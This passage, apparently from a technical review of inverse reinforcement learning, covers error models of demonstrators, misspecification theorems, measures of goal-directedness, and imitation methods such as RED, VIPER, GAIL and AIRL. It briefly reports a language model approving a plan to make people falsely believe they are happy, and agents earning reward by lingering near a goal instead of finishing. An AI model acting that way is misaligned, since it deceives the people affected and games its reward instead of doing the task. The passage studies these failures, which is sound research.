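Accuracy, the usual standard for judging a model, can't guide the learner here because the table is already perfectly accurate. An agent that follows the table will do exactly as well as the person. To do better, it has to depart from the table in the right places, which requires a model of the person's mistakes. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning.

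Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle, and a typicality reward is enough to do it. If the courier takes Mill Lane one morning in 20 through inattention, an agent that always takes the most common road will do better than the courier. When mistakes are systematic, the most common action is the mistake. If most people save too little for retirement, an agent that maximizes typicality will also save too little. Christiano thinks simple error models can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

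### When the model of mistakes is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans simulate a learner with the wrong model of human error. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it is very confident that completing the task matters less to her than avoiding the effort. When she finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

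Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind are harmless. A learner that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses by the exponential rule, still finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one. (If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent.) How much more frequent the best action is doesn't matter. Alice fails this condition because she waits on days when working would serve her better. For the learner to rank all policies correctly, and not just identify the best ones, the demonstrator must follow the exponential rule exactly, although the learner can be wrong about the noise level.

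These guarantees require the learner to know the discount factor and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) define a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

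Their explanation uses three states, in which a person can go from a start to a finish either directly or through a stopover. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.94 but the learner assumes 0.95. The person chooses the stopover because it is worth 5 points more than the direct route. The learner could explain this with a reward of 0 for going directly, −945 for going to the stopover and 1,000 for continuing from it, since 0.95 × 1,000 − 945 = 5. With the person's real discount factor, the same reward makes the stopover worth 0.94 × 1,000 − 945 = −5, so an agent that planned with this reward and the correct discount factor would go directly, unlike the person.

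The example depends on enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the learner had used 10 points for continuing instead of 1,000, the error would have shifted the value of the stopover by only 0.1 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that restricting the rewards a learner may consider could avoid the problem, provided the true reward isn't excluded. A preference for simple or modest rewards can therefore help once the form of the planner is fixed, in a way it didn't when the planner could be anything.

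A demonstrator who is almost indifferent poses a different problem. Two people who go left 51% and 49% of the time have nearly the same policy but opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking almost completely.

### Where the missing information can come from

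People often agree when they infer each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example, that people usually try to get what they want, would rule out the reversed goal.

Language models might supply such assumptions, since they learn from a great deal of human writing about goals and mistakes. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, discusses this idea in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She expects capable models to have a good idea of what people would disapprove of. She thinks the difficulty is making that knowledge the target of optimization. One of her examples is a plan to make people falsely believe they are happy. A model approved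 the plan when asked only for a yes or no, but rejected it when also asked to explain its answer.

Another approach is to learn how behavior relates to goals from examples labeled with the true reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the reward in a given state from several recordings of behavior. They used simulated robot tasks, typically 1,280 of them, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards.

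In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached toward the goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.903, and three methods that imitate the demonstrators or assume they are competent scored 0 or less. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators aimed at the wrong place, in the extreme case at the mirror image of the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues found that systematic errors did little harm as long as different goals produced different behavior. Labeled examples can therefore determine the reward's sign, which a preference for simplicity leaves undetermined.

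But the method needs a lot of labels. In the pick-up task with another set of misleading demonstrations, reducing the data to 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The labels also came from a simulator, and nobody has a comparable list of people's true rewards. Researchers could give participants a known goal by paying them for points in a game, but would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals. The method's theoretical guarantee similarly assumes that behavior in training and in use comes from the same distribution.

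**Asking about the gaps.** A learner can also ask the demonstrator. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a movement τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

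Here φᵢ is a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much the person attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects behavior, so we can't distinguish indifference from inattention by observing behavior. This is a small version of the problem of separating planner from reward.

The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. To avoid asking about irrelevant objects, the method can use a language model to select the features a typical person would care about. This selection relies on a normative assumption from outside the demonstrations.

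Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave three extra demonstrations per task in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behavior, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. The differences were statistically clear but small. The experimenters had told participants all four goals of the task in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. So the study shows that directing people's attention improves their demonstrations, but it doesn't test whether the robot can distinguish inattention from indifference.

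Demonstrators who know that someone is learning from them can make their goals easier to infer. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models a teacher who chooses the path from which an observer would most readily infer the right reward. To teach even numbers, such a teacher would give 2, 18 and 202 as examples instead of 2, 2 and 2.

In one of their experiments, 60 people moved across a grid to a goal. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or make the player lose two points. Half the participants simply did the task. The other half, the teachers, knew that someone would watch their moves and then use what the moves showed on a new grid. Teachers revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, often by looping across safe colored tiles to show that they were safe. They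 took longer routes but won about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations, even though it treats all demonstrators as just doing the task.

Ho and colleagues helped the algorithm by not allowing it to assign positive rewards to any tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have explained people's loops across orange tiles by assigning those tiles positive rewards. R_π would also fit these demonstrations perfectly, but it would give an agent one point for every step of every loop.

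## How can one tell whether behavior is aimed at a goal at all?

A reward can encode a demonstrator's goal only if the demonstrator has one. Finding a reward that fits the behavior doesn't prove there is a goal, because R_π, which gives 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, fits a falling stone just as well as a person with a plan. Psychologists studied an easier version of this problem when they asked what infants understand about a reaching hand.

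### Old path or old goal

In an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward (1998), infants, some only five or six months old, watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then swapped places, and the hand reached either left for the bear or right for the ball. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence* (2023) recounts that they looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear.

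If the infants had judged the reach by how familiar the movement looked, the new path should have surprised them more. They seem to have expected the hand to want the ball. But the experiment is evidence of how infants interpret a reach, not of whether the reach is aimed at a goal. Infants also attribute preferences to a box in a puppet show, which has none, if it appears to move by itself.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned such experiments into tests for machines. One test shows a model eight short animations in which a shape moves to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places, and the model passes if it rates a move to the old object as less surprising than a move to the old location. Guessing would score 50%. Two of the three neural networks scored 48.3% and 47.6%, mostly because they predicted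 that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. The third, which used behavior cloning, scored 26.3% because it had learned the location and predicted the old path about three times in four. The training data included 10,000 episodes in which shapes kept going to one object wherever it appeared, but the trips were much shorter than those in the test.

Those results are now dated. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead used a probabilistic model whose designers specified how agents and trials relate. A 2023 study by Stojnić and colleagues compared infants and neural networks directly. According to *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), the infants expected actions to be directed at objects, while the models often expected them to be directed at locations.

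A newer experiment examines a machine's own behavior instead of its expectations about others. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They rotated and reflected the mazes, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how close the model's moves were to optimal, which is hard to explain if it was repeating habitual moves.

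The model did less well with a key added. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. It may do this because keys usually matter in puzzles like this, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The same agent can evidently pursue a goal and also go after something that only resembles part of the usual solution.

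### Every behavior maximizes something

Coherence arguments might seem to show that any sufficiently intelligent system must be pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the usual example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. This person would pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up with the same fruit and less money. According to these arguments, an agent that avoids all such losses must be maximizing the expected value of some utility function (a reward function over outcomes or whole histories).

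Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows why this doesn't follow. Take any policy, and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h,a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

This is the same construction as R_π, except that it uses the whole history instead of the current state. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximizes its own version of U, so we can't conclude that behavior is aimed at a goal just because some utility function fits it.

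Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but objects to what people infer from it on two grounds. First, an argument can show that some behavior is more likely without ruling any out. Second, coherence concerns the preferences an agent actually has, and inventing preferences that make its behavior look coherent doesn't show that the agent has them.

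Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had for $5. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it wants a good membership and more money for its user, its choices work against each other, and it or its makers have a reason to change them. Grace thinks such changes will usually make behavior look more goal-directed, because an agent that stops undoing its own work achieves more of what it wants.

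She also compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably leave once the argument is over.

Grace's reply is convincing about agents that already have preferences, but it doesn't restore the inference from behavior to goals, because the cars in her example look identical until one drives off. AI Impacts adds that the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to matter and may not apply at all to something without preferences.

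A learner therefore needs a stricter test than whether some reward fits. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes asking whether a goal gives the best or shortest way to predict the system. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modeled the world and then chose the action with the highest U would be longer and no more accurate. Shah objects that the best model many people have of a laptop is that it wants something. This is a fair objection to letting the observer choose the "best model" by intuition, and the next step is to write down the competing models.

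### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with two families of models. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some probability of error. Each family assigns a probability to the observed actions, averaged over all its members. Call these probabilities M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the two families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

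P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The experiment used a triangle moving through a small walled grid with four colored balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each explanation's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behavior | Device | Agent |
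|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behavior, because a device that reacts only to what is in front of it would rarely get there.

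Whether behavior is classified as goal-directed depends on which models are compared. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. When the modeled agents could not change goals, the agent score was 92.14, worse than the device score of 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues allowed changes of goal, the agent score dropped to 30.30. Similarly, an agent with the goal of completing laps would have explained the circles, but the models included no such agent.

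Making the list of devices as long as possible creates the opposite problem. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device is a planner containing a utility function. Every agent is then also a device, with a description longer by the fixed length of the planner's code. This added length resembles the constants in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and it limits how strongly any behavior can favor the agent family. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take long to run, which weakens the equivalence between agents and devices.

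The method also doesn't require deliberation. One example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play strong Go by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot about how it plays.

### Goal-directedness as predictive power

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a given goal improves on random guessing. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) starts from a candidate utility function U and the soft-optimal policies π_β for it. Here β is the inverse of the noise constant μ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. For a standard sequential decision problem with k actions available at each step, the score of a policy π is

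MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions, and the average is over what the agent with policy π does. We choose the level of competence at which the goal best predicts the behavior, then subtract from that prediction's score the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for random guessing is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

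Multiplying the utility by a constant leaves the score unchanged, and so does reversing the utility's sign. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the definition allows negative values of β. MEG therefore doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

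The measure avoids Shah's problem only if the user chooses the right variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness toward something else, such as the states the actions lead to. They think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would be uninformative.

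One of their experiments used a grid in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for that goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over states. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares explained its behavior better than the reward it was optimizing.

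### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern extreme cases, such as a maze with no cheese, or one with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that wandering at random is then as good as any other strategy, so every mouse is equally directed toward the outcome. MEG does give every mouse the same score, zero, because the goal predicts behavior no better than chance when no action affects the utility. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a zero doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

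A harder objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the cliff experiment, the measure rated a narrower goal above the real one. An experiment can often distinguish two specific candidates, for instance by replacing the cheese with another food. In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) ran six similar experiments on whether 12-month-olds take a reach to be aimed at one particular object or at a category of objects. But there are endless possible distinctions, and an experiment only settles the ones it tests. For a learned reward, the most important distinctions are those that would change what an optimizer does.

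Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the standard models assume a single decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away could be bluffing. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious limitation when the data record people's behavior in traffic or in markets.

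Researchers can also look for evidence of goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of language models to detect whether fine-tuning had graded every token (a word or part of a word) or only a few. They treat grading only a few tokens as a stand-in for training toward distant goals. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a second set of math problems. However, detecting how a model was trained does not by itself show what goal the model has, if any.

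In a simpler version, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then asked another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that different internals can implement the same goal, so no common internal feature identifies it. The experiment is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, because sorting data points is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here, and raw weights are hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues instead trained probes on their maze-walker's activations and recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

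*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the best answer to the critique. It concedes that a formal measure still depends on interpretation, but argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate goals. Two researchers who use the same candidates and data will get the same number, even if neither can prove that the candidates were the right ones. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

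### When the demonstrator acts from habit

A habit is a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, a response to a situation that doesn't depend on what it will achieve this time. We can use MacDermott and colleagues' formula to see when such a habit would be mistaken for a goal. Suppose one mouse always goes to the cheese and another always turns left out of habit.

| | Score for wanting cheese | Score for wanting the left end |
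|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the left: cheese-seeker | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese always on the left: habitual mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese on either side: cheese-seeker | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cheese on either side: habitual mouse | 0 | 0.69 |

As long as the cheese stays on the left, the habitual mouse gets the highest possible score for wanting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behavior only in the situations it came from, and they suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behavior. Excluding actions from the utility function isn't enough to keep a habit from scoring as a goal. The mouse's score for wanting the left end stays at 0.69 wherever the cheese is, because turning left always leads there.

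The courier's habit could even look like the opposite of a goal. Suppose the bridge is now closed on half of all mornings, and the courier sees the sign but takes Bridge Road regardless. This saves 6 minutes when the bridge is open and loses 14 when it is closed, so the courier does worse on average than someone who chooses by coin toss. MEG for delivery speed is 0.07, with a negative β, which means that the utility function for speed predicts the courier's choices slightly better than chance if we assume the courier is trying to be late. An IRL algorithm that fitted a value per minute to these mornings would produce a reward that favors longer drives.

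Before trusting a learned reward, one could therefore check whether it predicts the demonstrator's behavior under changed dynamics better than a plain copy of the demonstrator's habits does. If the copy predicts better, the demonstrations give no good reason to call the reward a goal. In that case, a reward that encodes only typical behavior hasn't missed a goal, because those actions contain nothing more to describe.

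The courier did once have a reason for choosing Bridge Road. Evidence of that reason is more likely to appear in records from the first weeks on the job, when the courier was still trying both roads and a slow trip could change the next morning's choice.

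## Which methods for learning from demonstrations score typicality by design?

Several widely used methods reward behavior only for how closely it resembles the demonstrations, so they would learn the courier's habit regardless of the reason for it. Other methods try to infer a goal from the same demonstrations, which requires an added assumption.

### Staying where the expert has been

In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) deliberately start from a reward much like R_π, which gives one point for doing what the demonstrator does. An agent with this reward will learn to copy the demonstrator exactly if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and the agent can try every action.

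A robot can't try every action, because its motor commands vary continuously and random exploration would almost never hit the right one. Random Expert Distillation (RED) therefore gives partial credit for coming close. It uses two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each pair of state and action into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers, but only from pairs in the demonstrations. Its errors are small near the demonstrations and larger elsewhere, so they can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

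r(s,a) = exp(−σ‖f̂(s,a) − f(s,a)‖²)

Wang and colleagues choose the constant σ so that the demonstrator's own actions score close to 1.

This is a coarser kind of typicality than log π(a|s), because it depends on whether the demonstrator does something and barely on how often. With enough recorded mornings, Mill Lane would score about as high as Bridge Road. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a demonstrator takes every possible action at least occasionally, unlimited data would make the reward flat, but they reply that with so much data one could simply clone the behavior.

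Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent to fool a classifier. In tests on five simulated robot-control tasks with four demonstrations each, RED did about as well as GAIL or better on four tasks, and its results usually varied less. On a walking task, RED scored 4,481 ± 21, against 4,878 ± 2,848 for GAIL. On the fifth task, which simulates a running cheetah, RED scored 3,072 against GAIL's 4,516, even though its agent started from a cloned policy.

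RED's advantage was clearest in a driving simulator. A person drove once along a track with obstacles, and each method then had to drive as far as possible without a collision. On a track of 7,485 units, RED averaged 4,825, behavior cloning 1,033 and GAIL 795. RED's reward fell to about zero in collisions and near-collisions, although nobody had labeled these as bad. The person had never hit anything, so every collision was unfamiliar. Any run that ended in an unfamiliar state also received a penalty. But the reward would presumably also fall for a safe maneuver that the person had never needed.

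### Matching a video of the expert

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, measure familiarity with a model that predicts the next frame of expert videos. Their method, VIPER, rewards an agent according to how probable each new frame x is, given the frames before it:

r = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) + β r_expl

The second term rewards exploration, because agents that don't explore tend to settle into a few very predictable behaviors. The videos need no labels for actions or rewards.

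VIPER scores the next video frame rather than the action that caused it, which makes it more robust than log π(a|s). In the two-room game, arriving in room A would stay probable after the corridors were swapped, as long as the scene looked the same, so the agent would still go to A. The closed bridge would be harder to handle, because if the videos show only trips across the bridge, VIPER assigns low probability to the frames of a detour even when the detour is the only way to deliver the parcel.

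Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks. Agents trained with VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks. On six robot-arm tasks, they beat agents trained on the true reward. That reward arrived only after a long sequence of correct actions, whereas VIPER gives feedback at every frame.

VIPER also generalized to a combination of robot arm and task that was missing from its training videos. The videos showed one arm doing 23 tasks and another doing 30, with 20 tasks in common, but never showed the second arm in a task with a saucepan. The video model gave real demonstrations of that combination a higher probability than random movements, and an agent learned the task from the model's reward. VIPER scores how well behavior matches the model's predictions of a demonstration, so it can be useful wherever those predictions are good.

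The video model's predictions cover the whole image, however. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. When the opponent scored during the agent's training, the agent began to play more erratically because the video model had not been trained on such screens. Hiding the scoreboard from the model made play more stable.

Later work has tried to reduce this sensitivity to appearance. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, found that VIPER performed reasonably well when the learner's simulated body was gray and the demonstrator's was orange, but collapsed when the learner's body was thicker. Their method, XIPER, translates each frame into the demonstrator's appearance and then scores it as VIPER would. It did better than VIPER on most tasks. XIPER still rewards typicality, but it counts a wider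 range of appearances as typical.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more damaging result in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. When they added VIPER's reward as extra guidance to a reward for completing the task, agents' average success fell from 56.8% to 39.9% on 12 robot tasks in one benchmark, and from 74.6% to 40.9% on four tasks in another. The 2023 robot-arm tests used other tasks and another learning algorithm, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the newer one shows that rewarding familiar behavior can distract an agent from a task it is already rewarded for completing.

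One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that a high familiarity score doesn't indicate whether the agent is making progress. Their own method, DiTaR, computes a score φ for how well recent movement fits the learned course of the task, and rewards the change in that score:

r_t = φ_t − φ_{t−Δt}

When added up over an episode, these differences mostly cancel, leaving the last scores minus the first ones, so an agent can't accumulate reward just by staying familiar. DiTaR is also designed to remove irrelevant visual detail before scoring. Heavy changes in lighting shifted its reward for the same expert behavior by 19.4%, compared with 49.7% for VIPER. Success rates rose to 94.3% and 87.5% on the two benchmarks. DiTaR's training videos were much more varied than VIPER's, which may explain part of the gain. The agents also still relied on the separate reward for completing the task. *Dream2Reward*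 (2026) moves further from typicality by predicting the change that success would cause and checking whether that change occurred.

### Fooling a classifier

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016. A classifier D learns to estimate the probability that a pair of state and action came from the agent and not from the expert. The agent earns −log D, so it does best when its behavior passes for the expert's. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write out what this reward becomes with a perfect classifier. If p_E and p_π are the frequencies of a pair in the expert's and the agent's behavior, then

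D = p_π / (p_E + p_π), and so r = log(1 + p_E/p_π)

The reward depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. Suppose an agent learning from the courier starts by choosing between the two roads at random.

| | Courier | Agent at first | Reward at first | Agent after imitation | Reward after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Road | 95% | 50% | 1.06 | 95% | 0.69 |
| Mill Lane | 5% | 50% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.69 |

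At first the agent earns much more reward on Bridge Road, so it takes that road more often. Once its choices match the courier's, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. It outputs 0.5 for both roads, and both earn a reward of log 2. Training a new agent on this final reward would not favor Bridge Road. GAIL's useful product is the trained policy, and the reward is only a means of training it.

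Real classifiers rarely reach this point, but their final rewards may still mislead a new agent that starts by acting at random. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, note that by the end of training a classifier has spent a long time telling the expert from a nearly expert agent, and may no longer recognize a beginner's mistakes. They propose averaging over classifiers from earlier stages of training.

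During training, the changing reward has an advantage over a fixed one. It is highest for whatever the agent does too rarely, which drives exploration, and GAIL can succeed with as few as 200 recorded state-action pairs. Wang and colleagues found that RED's fixed reward deteriorates when demonstrations are sparse. But in tasks that end at a goal, GAIL gives some reward at every step, so an agent can get more by moving around near the goal than by finishing. To fix this, Wang and colleagues multiply the classifier's reward by RED's score, which favors stopping at the goal because the expert stopped there.

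### Separating the goal from the route

The information that GAIL's classifier loses can be kept by building the agent's policy into the classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where D is now the probability that the behavior came from the expert, π is the agent's current policy, and f is the part that the classifier learns. When imitation succeeds, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But this is possible only if exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f ends up as the log probability of the expert's actions. A new agent could learn from f, but f is a pure typicality reward.

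Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h absorbs potential shaping. Fu and colleagues show that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action has a single certain outcome, and the connections between states meet a further condition. An engineer can then discard h and train a new agent on g alone.

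They tested this by changing the environment after learning the reward. In a small maze, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right around it afterward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The policy learned with GAIL scored −29.9 because it kept trying the old path, which was now blocked. In the other test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward and then lost the use of its two front legs.

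| Ant with disabled legs | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, reused | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

The comparison with GAIL is somewhat unfair, since AIRL's agents could practice in the new environment and GAIL's policy couldn't adapt. A better comparison is with the version of AIRL whose reward can depend on actions. Those agents could practice too, but in the maze their reward still rewarded taking the blocked path. The state-only restriction therefore seems to account for the transfer. But on the cheetah task, where the environment didn't change, the restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

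Later researchers have questioned several of AIRL's assumptions. Luo and colleagues consider state-only rewards too restrictive, since what people want can also depend on actions. Their alternative keeps the actions but hides information that would help the classifier predict the next state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites several studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly.

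Fu and colleagues' condition on how states connect is also disputed. It requires a chain between any two states, in which each neighboring pair can be reached in one step from some common state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes theoretical cases that meet this condition but in which AIRL can't recover the reward. The original proof has a gap because it needs all the states that can follow a given state to have the same potential, but when outcomes are random, only the average potentials have to agree.

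Both 2024 papers propose instead that the rank of P − I must be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and they attribute AIRL's poor transfer to noise in the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it.

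Their rank condition appears to be too weak. It can hold in a building of red and blue rooms where every move leads to a room of the other color. The agent there alternates between colors whatever it does, so an extra point for every red room wouldn't change its behavior, and no learner could detect it. If the building were later changed so that the agent could stay in a red room, a reward with the extra point might keep it there forever. Fu and colleagues' condition correctly excludes the original building, because no room in it leads to both colors.

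Even a correct condition would guarantee recovery of the reward only from perfect data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states and two actions in which experts from two environments determine the reward in theory. A learned reward under which both experts are almost optimal can still lead to very poor behavior in a new environment.

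### From classification to a goal in two steps

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the added assumption explicit. Its method, GenPQR, first uses behavior cloning by ordinary classification to estimate log π(a|s), the reward that scores only how typical an action is in a given state.

The second step needs outside information about the reward in every state. In the simplest case, each state has one *anchor action* whose reward is known, such as doing nothing for a reward of zero. The method then estimates

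Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ E[Q(s', anchor)]

by repeated regression, and subtracts the anchor's value to get the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Q(s, anchor)

For example, suppose room A in the two-room game contains a prize. As before, γ is 1 and the demonstrator goes left, to room A, 90% of the time. Once there, the demonstrator takes the prize 8 times in 9. The learner knows that going right, leaving A without the prize, and leaving B are each worth zero.

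| Choice | How often | Typicality reward, log π | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, to A | 90% | −0.105 | 0 |
| Go right, to B | 10% | −2.303 | 0 (known) |
| Take the prize in A | 89% | −0.118 | 2.079 |
| Leave A without the prize | 11% | −2.197 | 0 (known) |
| Leave B | 100% | 0 | 0 (known) |

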